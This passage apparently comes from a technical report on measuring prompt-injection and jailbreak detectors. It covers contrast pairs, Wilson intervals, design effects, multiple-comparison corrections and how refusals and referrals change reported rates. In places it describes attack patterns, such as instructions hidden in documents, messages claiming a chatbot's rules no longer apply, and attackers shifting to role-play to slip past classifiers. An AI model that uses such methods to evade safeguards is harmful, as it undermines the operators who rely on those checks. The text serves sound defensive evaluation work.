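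The first reason to judge the request rather than the technique is that users with harmless requests can otherwise get blocked. Some techniques in BELLS-O, such as translation and structured data, also have innocent uses. A Bengali speaker with a question about cooking isn't attacking anything, and programmers routinely send structured data to language models. A detector that reacts to the technique also does little to separate dangerous requests from safe ones. Lakera Guard's rates for the two are only 13.4 points apart.

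The case for judging the wrapper is that some wrappers serve only to get past a safeguard. Someone who tells a chatbot that its rules no longer apply and then asks for a cake recipe may be testing the method before using it for something worse, so an operator may want to know about the attempt whatever the request. Waibl and colleagues accept a similar argument elsewhere in the benchmark, where they hold that a detector should block dangerous prompts without having to work out whether a particular jailbreak would succeed.

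Prompt injection gives the second view more support, because the harm can come from who gives the instruction. Biswas counts an instruction hidden in a document as an attack even if it only makes the language model answer in emoji, because it overrides what the user asked for. He also considers content, though, and left out injected tasks such as recommending a book, on the grounds that a detector is arguably right to give them a low score.

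The better rule depends on the wrapper and on where the detector is used. For a public chatbot, flagging a harmless question because it is in Bengali or in a data format is plainly an error, but flagging an explicit attempt to cancel the chatbot's rules is much easier to defend. An instruction to the assistant in a stranger's email is suspicious even if the task is trivial. A suite can give each text two labels, one for the request and one for the wrapper, so that readers can apply their own rule to the same results.

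### Getting both halves of a contrast pair right

Contrast pairs also help identify a detector that flags everything. The both-correct rate, included in the results for the hypothetical email detector, is the share of pairs in which the detector classifies both texts correctly. It is 0% for a detector that flags every text and for one that flags none.

The rate is linked to the two ordinary ones. If a detector flags a share $d$ of the attacks and a share $f$ of the twins, its both-correct rate $B$ must lie within these limits:

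$$\max(0,\ d - f) \;\le\; B \;\le\; \min(d,\ 1 - f)$$

For example, if the detection rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 60%, $B$ could be anywhere from 30% to 40%. The average of the detection rate and the share of twins passed (40%) would be 65%, which looks much better.

*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* reports results on 120 pairs of texts. In each pair, the same instruction appears once as a normal part of a document, such as a manual, and once as an injected command. The paper gives the accuracy on single texts and the both-correct rate, which is the share of pairs with both texts classified correctly. The other columns are calculated from those two figures.

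| Detector | Single texts correct (%) | Pairs with both correct | Pairs with one correct | Pairs with neither correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own detector | 87.5 | 90 (75.0%) | 30 | 0 |
| ProtectAI | 76.7 | 65 (54.2%) | 54 | 1 |
| Keyword filter | 58.8 | 21 (17.5%) | 99 | 0 |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 54.2 | 11 (9.2%) | 108 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 48.8 | 32 (26.7%) | 53 | 35 |

Prompt-Guard gave both texts the same verdict in 108 of the 120 pairs, so its decision rarely depended on how the document used the instruction. Its score of 54.2% on single texts doesn't show this, because a detector that responded to the context but often got it wrong could score the same.

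Llama Guard's both-correct rate is nearly three times as high, but this doesn't make it the better detector. Tossing a coin for each text in a pair would get both right in about 30 pairs, one right in 60 and neither in 30, close to Llama Guard's 32, 53 and 35. The number of pairs with neither correct is therefore worth reporting too. A detector that uses the context should have far more pairs with both correct than with neither, as ProtectAI does.

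The 75.0% for the paper's own detector is probably too high, since its training data came from the same language model that wrote the pairs. The labels are also uncertain, because a second language model checked them without access to the first one's answers and disagreed with at least one label in roughly half of the pairs. The paper kept all 120 pairs on the grounds that the way they were constructed guarantees the labels. Some of the pairs that a detector seems to get half right may therefore have one wrong label.

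## How many test cases a category needs

A test with 400 attacks measures an overall detection rate fairly well. If a classifier catches 360 of them, its true rate probably lies between 87% and 93%. If the same test covers 20 categories equally, each category has only 20 attacks. A result of 18 out of 20 fits any true rate from 70% to 97%.

The true rate here is the share of cases the classifier would catch if the supply of cases produced in the same way were endless. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary population. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from one sample, using a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. It accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. If everyone who wrote cases for a category thought of the same easy wording, the interval may be narrow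 but far from the rate on real attacks.

### Intervals for small categories

Miller recommends the simplest formula, which relies on the central limit theorem: the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. If a classifier catches a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ attacks, the 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

This breaks down for small categories and very good classifiers. If the classifier catches all 50 attacks, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if 50 cases had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates would make the observed result unsurprising. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

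$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the classifier catches 5 of 10 attacks, the numerator is 0.692 ± 0.365 and the denominator is 1.384, so the interval runs from 24% to 76%. If it catches 50 of 50, the numerator is 1.038 ± 0.038 and the denominator is 1.077, so the interval runs from 93% to 100%.

| Attacks caught | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
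|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% | 24% to 76% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% |
| 88 of 100 | 82% to 94% | 80% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the simple formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test's own results thousands of times, were also too narrow. If a classifier caught every attack, for example, every resample also has a 100% detection rate, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all true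 rates as equally likely. For 5 out of 10, the Bayesian range is 23% to 77%, so close to the Wilson range that the choice hardly matters.

Both sides accept the simple formula for tests with thousands of independent questions, but categories are rarely that large. The formula also becomes less reliable as the detection rate approaches 100%, which is where developers want it to be. A classifier with a true detection rate of 98% has a 36% chance of catching all 50 attacks in a category, and whenever it does, the formula gives an interval that excludes 98%.

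Waibl and colleagues use Wilson intervals for single rates in BELLS-O, partly because several systems had no false positives. Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of 1,100 harmful requests overall, with an interval of 93.4% to 96.1%. It detected 88% of the 100 requests on cheating and spam, and with so few requests the interval is about five times as wide. In one of Young's categories of ten prompts, a score of 50% would have an interval of 24% to 76%.

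These intervals also leave out uncertainty about prompts that produced no usable verdict. Waibl and colleagues exclude written refusals and unreadable replies from the rates, which removes about a fifth of the direct requests for one model, gpt-oss-20b. An operator would still have to decide how to handle those messages.

### When a classifier misses nothing

A perfect score has an easy approximation called the rule of three. If the true miss rate is $q$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-q)^n$. The largest miss rate that still gives a perfect score at least 5% of the time is the solution of

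$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier misses none of 50 test cases, its miss rate is at most about 6%, with 95% confidence. To claim a miss rate below 1%, a tester needs about 300 cases without a miss (299 by the exact formula). The Wilson interval for 50 out of 50 gives a slightly higher limit, about 7%, because it is two-sided and leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

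The same rule applies to false positives. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 benign requests in BELLS-O, but its actual false-positive rate on such requests could be as high as 1%. A tester would need about 3,000 benign texts with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

One miss raises the total number of cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% to 473, and two misses raise it to 628. The tester has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the stated confidence too high. A developer who fixes the classifier after a miss needs 300 new cases to show the same thing.

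### Why cases from one template count for less

All these formulas assume independent cases. Ten cases from one template usually aren't independent, since a classifier that recognises "I hate [group]" for one group will probably recognise it for most others. If the classifier always gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, the ten cases provide no more information than one.

Let $m$ be the number of cases per template and $r$ the correlation between results for two cases from the same template, with 0 meaning no connection and 1 meaning that they always agree. The design effect, a measure from survey research, is

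$$1 + (m-1)r$$

The effective number of cases is the number of cases divided by the design effect. For 100 cases split evenly among 10 templates, with a correlation of 0.5 between cases from the same template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 100 cases count as about 18 independent cases. HateCheck fills most of its templates with seven group names, and at the same correlation, seven cases from one template would count as fewer than two.

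Filling the template slots with more words barely increases the effective number of test cases. Expanding the 10 templates from 100 cases to 1,000 raises it only from 18 to just under 20, and further expansion would never take it past 20. Spreading the original 100 cases over 50 templates raises it to 67.

The hypothetical email detector in the section on building suites caught 49 of 50 open orders and 12 of 50 with disguised spelling. Each category had ten templates with five cases each, so if cases from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 cases give about as much information as 17 independent ones. The interval for open orders then widens from 90–99.6% to 78–99.9%, and the interval for disguised spelling is 10–48%. The suite is far too small to support a claim of 98% detection, but it is large enough to show that disguised spelling is a serious weakness.

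#### How strong is the correlation in practice?

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on language models, though not on classifiers. In one experiment, scores on 100 school maths problems generated from templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from 10 templates. The correlation within a template was 0.74, so the design effect was about 7.7.

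The standard deviation grows with the square root of the design effect, so the formula predicted that it would increase by a factor of 2.77. On held-out templates, the actual factor was 3.52. The comparison test with one problem per template used a large share of the available templates, which made its scores vary less than the formula assumes. A longer formula that accounts for this predicted 3.49.

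In a second experiment, on programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only 0.037. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. A tester therefore shouldn't assume a standard correlation, but can estimate it from a pilot test or from earlier classifiers' results on the same suite.

With plenty of templates, a tester can also calculate the correction from the results themselves. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which replaces the square root in the simple interval:

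$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

Here $SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if the classifier got case $i$ from template $c$ right and 0 if not, and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all cases. The added term grows when the classifier tends to get cases from the same template right or wrong together. On a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. On another reading test, the ratio was 1.10.

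This correction is unreliable when there are few templates. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were still too narrow on small tests, and that only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. With ten templates, Qiu found that nominal 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary intervals using a correlation from separate pilot data raised coverage to between 93% and 98%.

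Even a weak correlation can matter when many prompts share a request, as in the BELLS-O jailbreak data. In the main set, up to nine disguised prompts share each base request, and the median design effect is 1.8. In the BET set, more than 800 prompts share each of ten harmful requests, and the design effect is about 53. This implies a correlation of only about 0.06, but the more than 8,000 attacks provide only as much information as fewer than 160 independent ones. BET's benign prompts all wrap the same sentence, so Waibl and colleagues give no interval for its false-positive rate.

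The shared requests are less of a problem for rates calculated separately for each technique in the main set, because each base request appears only once in each group of techniques. The effective number of cases depends on both the suite and the rate the tester is calculating.

### The danger of picking out the worst category

A fixed list of categories can produce chance findings just as slice discovery can. Suppose that a classifier has a true detection rate of 90% in all 20 categories of a suite, with 20 independent cases in each. For any one category, the chance of catching 15 or fewer is 4.3%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does this badly is

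$$1 - (1 - 0.043)^{20} \approx 59\%$$

The usual confidence interval applies to a category chosen before the test, so a reader who singles out a category afterward for its low detection rate can still mistake a chance result for a weakness.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false finding by the number of comparisons. With 20 categories and an overall limit of 5%, each category gets a limit of 0.25%. In the example, the tester would call a category worse than 90% only if the classifier caught 13 or fewer of its 20 attacks. This keeps the chance of any false finding just below 5%, but it makes real weaknesses harder to prove. In a category with a true detection rate of 75%, the classifier would catch 13 or fewer only about one time in five.

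Holm's method gives the same protection and always detects at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference) with 5% divided by 20, the next smallest with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of findings that are false, rather than the chance of making even one false finding, which suits a developer who will check every suspicious category anyway.

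As in slice discovery, that check needs new cases. A tester could start with 20 cases in every category, then write 100 new cases for each of the five categories with the lowest detection rates. If the second round counts only the new cases, the tester corrects for five comparisons instead of 20.

Choosing how many comparisons to correct for takes some judgement. Waibl and colleagues compared only the five systems with the highest detection rates, which makes ten pairs and a p-value limit of 0.005 for each. Qwen3Guard's leads over two other guard models met that limit, with p-values of 0.002. Comparing all 24 systems that classified requests would have made 276 pairs and lowered the limit to about 0.0002, which neither lead would have met. Because the five systems were chosen by their results on the same data, correcting for only ten comparisons is somewhat lenient.

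### Comparing two classifiers on the same cases

When two classifiers have processed the same cases, looking at whether their separate intervals overlap wastes information. Some attacks are easy for both and others are hard for both, and neither kind shows which classifier is better. McNemar's test uses only the cases where the verdicts differ. Let $b$ be the number of attacks that only classifier A caught and $c$ the number that only classifier B caught. If the classifiers were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, so $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. With at least 25 disagreements, Waibl and colleagues calculate

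$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and convert it to a p-value. With fewer, they use the exact coin-toss probabilities.

The table compares Qwen3Guard with the next four systems on the 1,100 harmful requests. PolyGuard and Granite Guardian are guard models, and the other two are general language models.

| Other system | Caught only by Qwen3Guard | Caught only by the other | Qwen3Guard's lead (points) | p-value |
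|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 34 | 12 | 2.00 | 0.002 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 29 | 9 | 1.82 | 0.002 |
| Ministral 3B | 46 | 25 | 1.91 | 0.018 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40 | 23 | 1.55 | 0.044 |

Qwen3Guard's lead over Granite Guardian passes the 0.5% limit, but its larger lead over Ministral does not. Qwen3Guard and Ministral disagree on almost twice as many requests as Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian do, so a difference of this size could more easily be luck. For Qwen3Guard's lead over PolyGuard, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.002, while an analysis that ignored the pairing would give about 0.05. Miller calls the added precision from pairing "free", because it requires no extra cases.

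Individual categories often have too few disagreements between two classifiers for a firm conclusion. Suppose A catches 90 of 100 attacks and B catches 83, with nine caught only by A and two only by B. The exact p-value is 0.065, so even a seven-point lead could be due to chance. With five or fewer disagreements, the test can't reach the 5% level even if they all favor the same classifier.

Templates affect this test as well. For jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues used a version of McNemar's test that accounts for shared base requests. Two of the ten differences between leading systems that had seemed significant under the ordinary test were no longer significant.

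### Borrowing information from other categories

Corrections for multiple comparisons make a tester less likely to call a category weak, but they don't improve the estimate of its detection rate. A pooling model improves that estimate by using results from the other categories. If a classifier catches about 90% of attacks in most categories, a result of 14 out of 20 in one of them is probably due partly to a real weakness and partly to bad luck.

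A common version assumes that the categories' true rates vary around an average $\mu$. A number $s$ describes how similar they are, with higher values meaning more similar. After the classifier catches $x$ of the $n$ attacks in a category, the pooled estimate is

$$\frac{x + s\mu}{n + s}$$

This is the rate the category would have with $s$ extra cases at the average rate $\mu$. With $\mu$ = 90% and $s$ = 30, 14 out of 20 becomes 41 out of 50, or 82%. The raw rate for 140 out of 200 is also 70%, but its pooled estimate is 73%, because 30 extra cases change the rate of a larger category less. Bowyer and colleagues use a model with this structure for questions grouped by passage.

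The tester estimates $s$ from the data. With 20 cases per category and a true rate of 90% everywhere, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of 6.7 points by chance alone. If the observed rates vary by about that much, there is little sign of real differences between categories, and the model moves every estimate close to the average. If they vary much more, the estimates stay closer to the raw rates.

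Pooling is risky when a classifier misses nearly every attack of one kind. With the same values of $\mu$ and $s$, a category with 0 out of 20 detected would get an implausibly high estimate of 54%. Estimating $s$ from data that includes such a category would lower $s$ and reduce the error, but the model would still be based on the assumption that the categories are broadly alike, and suites exist largely to find the exceptions. Pooled estimates are useful for ranking small categories without giving too much weight to luck, as long as the raw counts appear beside them.

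### Variation between training runs

More test cases make the estimate for one trained classifier more precise, but they don't show whether another training run would give the same result. The hundred BERT runs tested on HANS, for example, gave different results.

Shire and Kim measured the uncertainty from both the choice of test cases and the training run. Their DeBERTa detector flagged an average of 31.4% of the 872 public hard-benign cases over five training runs. Resampling the cases gave an interval of 28.8% to 34.2%. The standard deviation between runs was 5.3 percentage points, so a single new run could easily land outside that interval.

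The difference can change a conclusion. After extra training, DistilBERT's false positives on the public cases fell by 7.1 points. Resampling the cases gave an interval of 5.8 to 8.4 points, well above zero. But when Shire and Kim compared the five runs before and after the training, the p-value was 0.13, because the size of the change varied so much from run to run. The interval shows that these particular trained detectors improved on cases like these, but not that the extra training would help if someone repeated it.

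A buyer of a finished classifier gets one set of weights, so they mainly need to know the uncertainty from the choice of test cases. A developer who claims that a training method works needs several training runs, and five aren't many. With five pairs of runs, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, one of the tests Shire and Kim used, can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so even DeBERTa's very large improvement on the cases written for the benchmark wasn't significant at the 5% level.

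Running the same trained classifier again on the same cases measures only the randomness in its answers. Waibl and colleagues ran most of the content-moderation systems in their study five times, and the standard deviation of accuracy was never more than 0.74 points. Averaging the runs reduces only the uncertainty from this randomness, so running 100 cases five times is less informative than running 500 different cases.

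Repeating a test on one occasion also can't show whether an online service will stay the same. GPT-5.2's detection rate on direct requests was 4.3 points lower than in a run about six months earlier, and Waibl and colleagues couldn't identify the reason. Some of their test settings had changed between the runs, so the drop may not be due to the model.

### Sample sizes for common claims

Miller recommends calculating before a test whether it has enough questions to detect the difference of interest. For a category suite, the number of cases needed depends on the miss rate the tester wants to claim. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of 20 categories would take about 6,000 independent attacks in total, with no misses. Showing a rate below 5% would take 1,180, and the tester could then add cases only in the categories where a miss would do the most damage.

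The table assumes 95% confidence. In the last three rows, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The right-hand column applies a design effect of 3, which assumes five cases per template and a correlation of 0.5 within each template. This adjustment is only a rough guide, especially for the rows about zero or one error.

| Claim | Independent cases | Cases at five per template |
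|---|---|---|
| The detection rate is within 10 points of the estimate | 93 | 279 |
| The detection rate is within 5 points of the estimate | 381 | 1,143 |
| The miss rate is below 10% (no misses) | 29 | 87 |
| The miss rate is below 5% (no misses) | 59 | 177 |
| The miss rate is below 1% (no misses) | 299 | 897 |
| The miss rate is below 1% (one miss) | 473 | 1,419 |
| The false-positive rate is below 0.1% (no false alarms) | 2,995 benign | 8,985 benign |
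| A category with a true rate of 75% is worse than 90%, after correction for 20 categories | about 80 | about 240 |
| One classifier catches 10 points more than another (verdicts differ on 16% of attacks) | about 125 | about 375 |
| One classifier catches 5 points more than another (verdicts differ on 8% of attacks) | about 250 | about 750 |

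## What a report of per-category detection rates should state

A suite with 20 categories produces 20 detection rates and, if every attack has a benign twin, 20 false-positive rates. A buyer comparing 30 guard models would have to read 1,200 figures, plus speed and price. Some benchmark makers therefore combine everything into one score, while others think a single score hides what a buyer most needs to know.

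### One score or a table

White Circle's *CircleGuardBench* (2025) ranks guard models by a single "integral score", which multiplies the F1 scores from several tests, then lowers the result for errors during the evaluation and for slow responses. White Circle, which develops guard models itself, argues that an accurate model can still fail in a product if it is too slow or blocks too many harmless requests, so a useful ranking has to include speed.

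Multiplying the F1 scores penalises uneven results. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 have a product of 0.51, while scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 have the same average but a product of 0.40. A buyer who wants no serious gaps may well prefer the product to the average.

The time penalty is harder to justify as a rule for all buyers. A guard model with a perfect F1 on every test gets 0.7 if it is as slow as White Circle's limit allows. The fastest possible model also gets 0.7 if its F1 is 0.7 on one test and perfect on the rest. The two scores are equal only because White Circle chose 0.7 as the maximum penalty. The trade might be reasonable for a chatbot whose users are waiting, but a company that checks stored messages overnight has no reason to give up accuracy for speed.

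Waibl and colleagues make this objection to CircleGuardBench and keep detection rate, false-positive rate, response time and cost separate in BELLS-O. Their prompt-injection results on two public datasets show why the measures should be separate. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of attacks and flagged 14.4% of benign texts, while PIGuard caught 92.1% and flagged 0.3%. Both took about 0.21 seconds per text. At those rates, on 100,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks, Lakera Guard would catch three or four more attacks than PIGuard and raise about 14,000 more false alarms.

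Most operators would choose PIGuard on these figures. An operator might not if a single injection could cause a disaster and staff can check every flag, so no fixed formula would suit both. Results on these two datasets also aren't enough to predict how either detector would do elsewhere, since PIGuard caught hardly any of the injections in AgentDojo when Liu tested it.

A compromise is to publish a headline score with its components beside it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks models by their average F1 on three datasets, and also shows the share of unsafe prompts caught and the share of safe prompts allowed. Artificial Analysis produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which has several models in the ranking, but describes the analysis as independent.

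The average gives each dataset equal weight so that the largest, ToxicChat, doesn't dominate. But F1, unlike the separate rates for unsafe and safe texts, depends on the mix of the two, which differs between datasets. A classifier that catches 90% of unsafe prompts and flags 5% of safe ones would have an F1 of 92% on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe, and 70% on ToxicChat, where about 7% are. The average of these two scores would measure neither the classifier's error rates nor its likely performance on anyone's traffic.

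### How the weights decide the ranking

Even a score made only from detection rates needs a rule for combining categories. Suppose two classifiers have the same false-positive rate and the following detection rates.

| Category | Share of attacks in last month's traffic | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 90% | 98% | 88% |
| Role-play | 8% | 60% | 90% |
| Encoded requests | 2% | 40% | 35% |

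Which classifier is better depends on the rule.

| Rule | Classifier A | Classifier B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every category | 66.0% | 71.0% | B |
| Weight by share of traffic | 93.8% | 87.1% | A |
| Lowest category only | 40.0% | 35.0% | A |
| Geometric mean of the categories | 61.7% | 65.2% | B |

Weighting by traffic estimates how many of last month's attacks each classifier would have caught, so it is the right rule for an operator who expects next month to be similar. But attackers trying to get past classifier A have a reason to switch to role-play. If role-play grew from 8% of attacks to more than about 25%, at the expense of plain requests, classifier B would have the higher rate.

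Equal weighting avoids guessing what attackers will do, but it gives the person who drew up the categories a lot of influence over the average. If the tester split role-play into three categories, each with the same detection rates as the original, A's average would fall to 63.6% and B's would rise to 78.6%, tripling the gap between them even though neither classifier had changed.

The lowest rate is useful for judging a classifier against a determined attacker, who needs only one method that works. It is also the rate most affected by chance. With 100 cases per category, the difference between 40% and 35% could easily be luck. A score based on the lowest rate also ignores B's 30-point lead on role-play.

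The geometric mean, which multiplies n rates and takes the nth root, is a milder way to penalise weak categories. On a public leaderboard of guard models, HiveTrace combines the dataset scores within each group of tests by harmonic mean, then combines the group scores by geometric mean. Its formula works only for groups with a score above zero, so a classifier that caught nothing in one group would need a special rule. Leaving that group out would reward the classifier for failing completely.

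Readers can use the table to calculate all four scores, or a fifth with weights that suit their own product, but they can't reconstruct the table from the score alone.

### What counts as a detection

The rates in the table depend on conventions that researchers often leave unstated. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* shows how large an effect these conventions can have. The defence, called CASCADE, can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Its developers audited their own evaluation by checking the stored record for each of 5,000 texts.

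The detection rate for semantic attacks was 52.5% with hand-written rules and 92.8% with a longer pipeline that also compares each text with known examples. But the second figure counts every referral as a detection. The pipeline blocked only 28 attacks of any kind, so it blocked at most 1.6% of the 1,780 semantic attacks. A third configuration adds a language model that reviews some of the referrals. The overall results for all three are below.

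| Configuration | Allowed | Referred | Blocked | Detection rate, referrals counted | Detection rate, blocks only | False-positive rate, referrals counted | False-positive rate, blocks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 2,784 | 0 | 2,216 | 61.1% | 61.1% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Pipeline | 1,525 | 3,424 | 51 | 94.8% | 0.8% | 11.7% | 1.5% |
| Pipeline with reviewing model | 1,525 | 1,932 | 1,543 | 94.8% | 42.3% | 11.7% | 4.7% |

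If referrals count as detections, the last two rows are identical, but the first of these systems would send 68.5% of all texts to human reviewers and the second 38.6%. Few companies could afford either. Publishing the three counts for each category would reveal this workload, which the detection rate and the false-positive rate do not show.

The records also showed that, contrary to what the developers had believed, the rules inside the pipeline differed from the rules tested alone. The rise from 52.5% to 92.8% therefore doesn't measure what the extra stages add. An early version of the paper had presented the results of the rules alone as those of the complete system.

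Some verdicts depended on a text's position in the test. The pipeline's normal blocking rule blocked 24 attacks, all among the first 48 texts, because the program used different thresholds during a warm-up period. Twelve of those attacks appeared again later, and the pipeline referred them instead of blocking them. A separate filter, meant for a chatbot's answers, blocked all the harmless texts that the pipeline blocked, including a question about how to reset a forgotten password. The program had mistakenly run this filter on the first 100 characters of each input.

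A report should state the threshold for referring a text. The original report omitted it, so the developers had to work it out from the code and records. The released code contained four possible values, and the deployment files set 0.42. The developers inferred that the real value was 0.36, because two steps in the program move certain scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold, and the records contain clusters of 158 scores at 0.31 and 88 at 0.34.

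#### Problems in the test cases

About two-thirds of the texts in the audit consist of a fixed wrapper around another text, which is nearly always in the collection too. Four wrappers contain only attacks and one contains only benign texts. A rule that checks only the wrapper would catch 72.8% of all the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than the hand-written rules.

Since the same texts appear with and without a wrapper, the developers could measure the wrapper's effect directly. The pipeline flagged 86.0% of attacks without a wrapper and 98.0% of the same attacks with one. The wrapper lowered the share of benign texts flagged from 21.2% to 3.2%. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, the pipeline had a detection rate of 85.8% and a false-positive rate of 21.1%. These rates are much worse than the 94.8% and 11.7% for the full collection, but probably closer to what a user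 would see.

Some gold labels were wrong too. The developers read a random sample of eight from the 143 texts that counted as false positives for the pipeline but not for the rules alone. One text, labeled benign, requested software to take over a vehicle's controls. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the labels don't cover. Eight texts are too few to estimate how common such labels are, but a careful reader would want to know that nobody had independently checked any of the 5,000 labels.

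The collection also divides its attacks into 31 finer types, and 15 of these contain a single text. The pipeline's detection rate was 0% on seven types, each with one text. Those seven rates would look like the most alarming results in the evaluation if they were printed without counts.

### Refusals, blocks and missing verdicts

A general language model asked to classify a text sometimes doesn't give a verdict. It may refuse to discuss the text, run out of space before answering or reply in a form that the tester's program can't read. The provider's safety filter may also stop the reply. A tester can count these cases as flags or misses, or leave them out.

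Suppose that a model receives 100 attacks, flags 64, passes 16 and gives no verdict on 20. Its detection rate is 84% if missing verdicts count as flags, 64% if they count as misses, and 80% (64 of 80) if the tester leaves them out. In general, if a share $u$ of attacks has no verdict and the model flags a share $d$ of the others, the detection rate can be anything from

$$(1-u)d \quad\text{to}\quad (1-u)d + u$$

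Waibl and colleagues count a block by the provider's filter as a flag, because it reflects the provider's judgement of the content. They leave out written refusals and unreadable replies. Chen and colleagues, who tested whether models can detect injections in web pages, publish two sets of results for Claude Fable 5.1, which refused 25% to 30% of the pages. How these cases are counted makes a large difference to the false-positive rates in both benchmarks.

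| Model and test | Blocks or refusals counted as flags | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, jailbreaks (Waibl and colleagues) | 14.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, jailbreaks (Waibl and colleagues) | 25.6% | 14.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web pages as HTML (Chen and colleagues) | 23.6% | 6.5% |

The last row implies that Fable 5.1 refused about 18% of the harmless pages. Its rank by F1 on HTML pages also changes, from third among the systems that Chen and colleagues tested if its refusals are excluded to eighth if they count as flags.

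Comparisons between models can shift in the same way. Under Waibl and colleagues' usual rule, gpt-oss-120b's detection rate on jailbreaks was 18.5 percentage points higher than that of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Counting written refusals as flags cuts the lead to 11.1 points. The smaller model refused 4,827 of the 21,277 prompts in their jailbreak and injection tests, and only 86 of those refusals were on benign prompts, though most of the prompts in these tests are harmful. Leaving out so many refusals probably makes the smaller model look worse at recognising harm than it is.

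The best rule for counting missing verdicts is the one that matches how the product handles them. If the product blocks any message the classifier fails to judge, a missing verdict counts as a flag, which is a false alarm when the message is benign. If the product lets such messages through, a missing verdict counts as a pass. Excluding missing verdicts matches neither product, but it is reasonable when the tester wants to study only the model's judgement. If a report gives the number of missing verdicts separately for attacks and benign texts, readers can apply whichever rule they need.

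### What standards and laws require

Developers have no general obligation to publish any of this. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the best-known proposal, recommends publishing a short document with every model. This model card should break results down by relevant factors, such as the group of people a text is about, give the decision threshold, and indicate uncertainty. One of the paper's two sample cards is for Perspective's toxicity classifier. Attack category would fit naturally as a factor, but the paper doesn't specify it.

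Technical standards are more general still. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of all kinds of machine-learning classifiers, so it isn't a guide to dividing attacks into categories. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of a voluntary guide to testing language models. A companion report, AI 800-3, demonstrates statistical models that estimate a benchmark's uncertainty and the difficulty of its questions together, which could help with small categories.

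NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on evaluations in July. It excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results, the two subjects on which a buyer of a guard model would most need advice.

European law comes closer to requiring error rates for each category. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from the smallest, to publish reports on their content moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. Under Article 42, the largest platforms must break these indicators down by official EU language. Platforms must also sort the posts they restrict by type of illegal content or rule violation. But neither article requires an error rate for each type, so a platform can publish how much hate speech and how much fraud it removed, with one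 accuracy figure for both.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to state in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used. The article also names several kinds of attack that a system may need protection from, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but it doesn't require a detection rate for each kind. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary content filters.

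None of the laws or proposals described here requires a separate rate for each attack category. The Digital Services Act would need only a small change to require one, because platforms already sort their decisions by type of content.

### What developers publish

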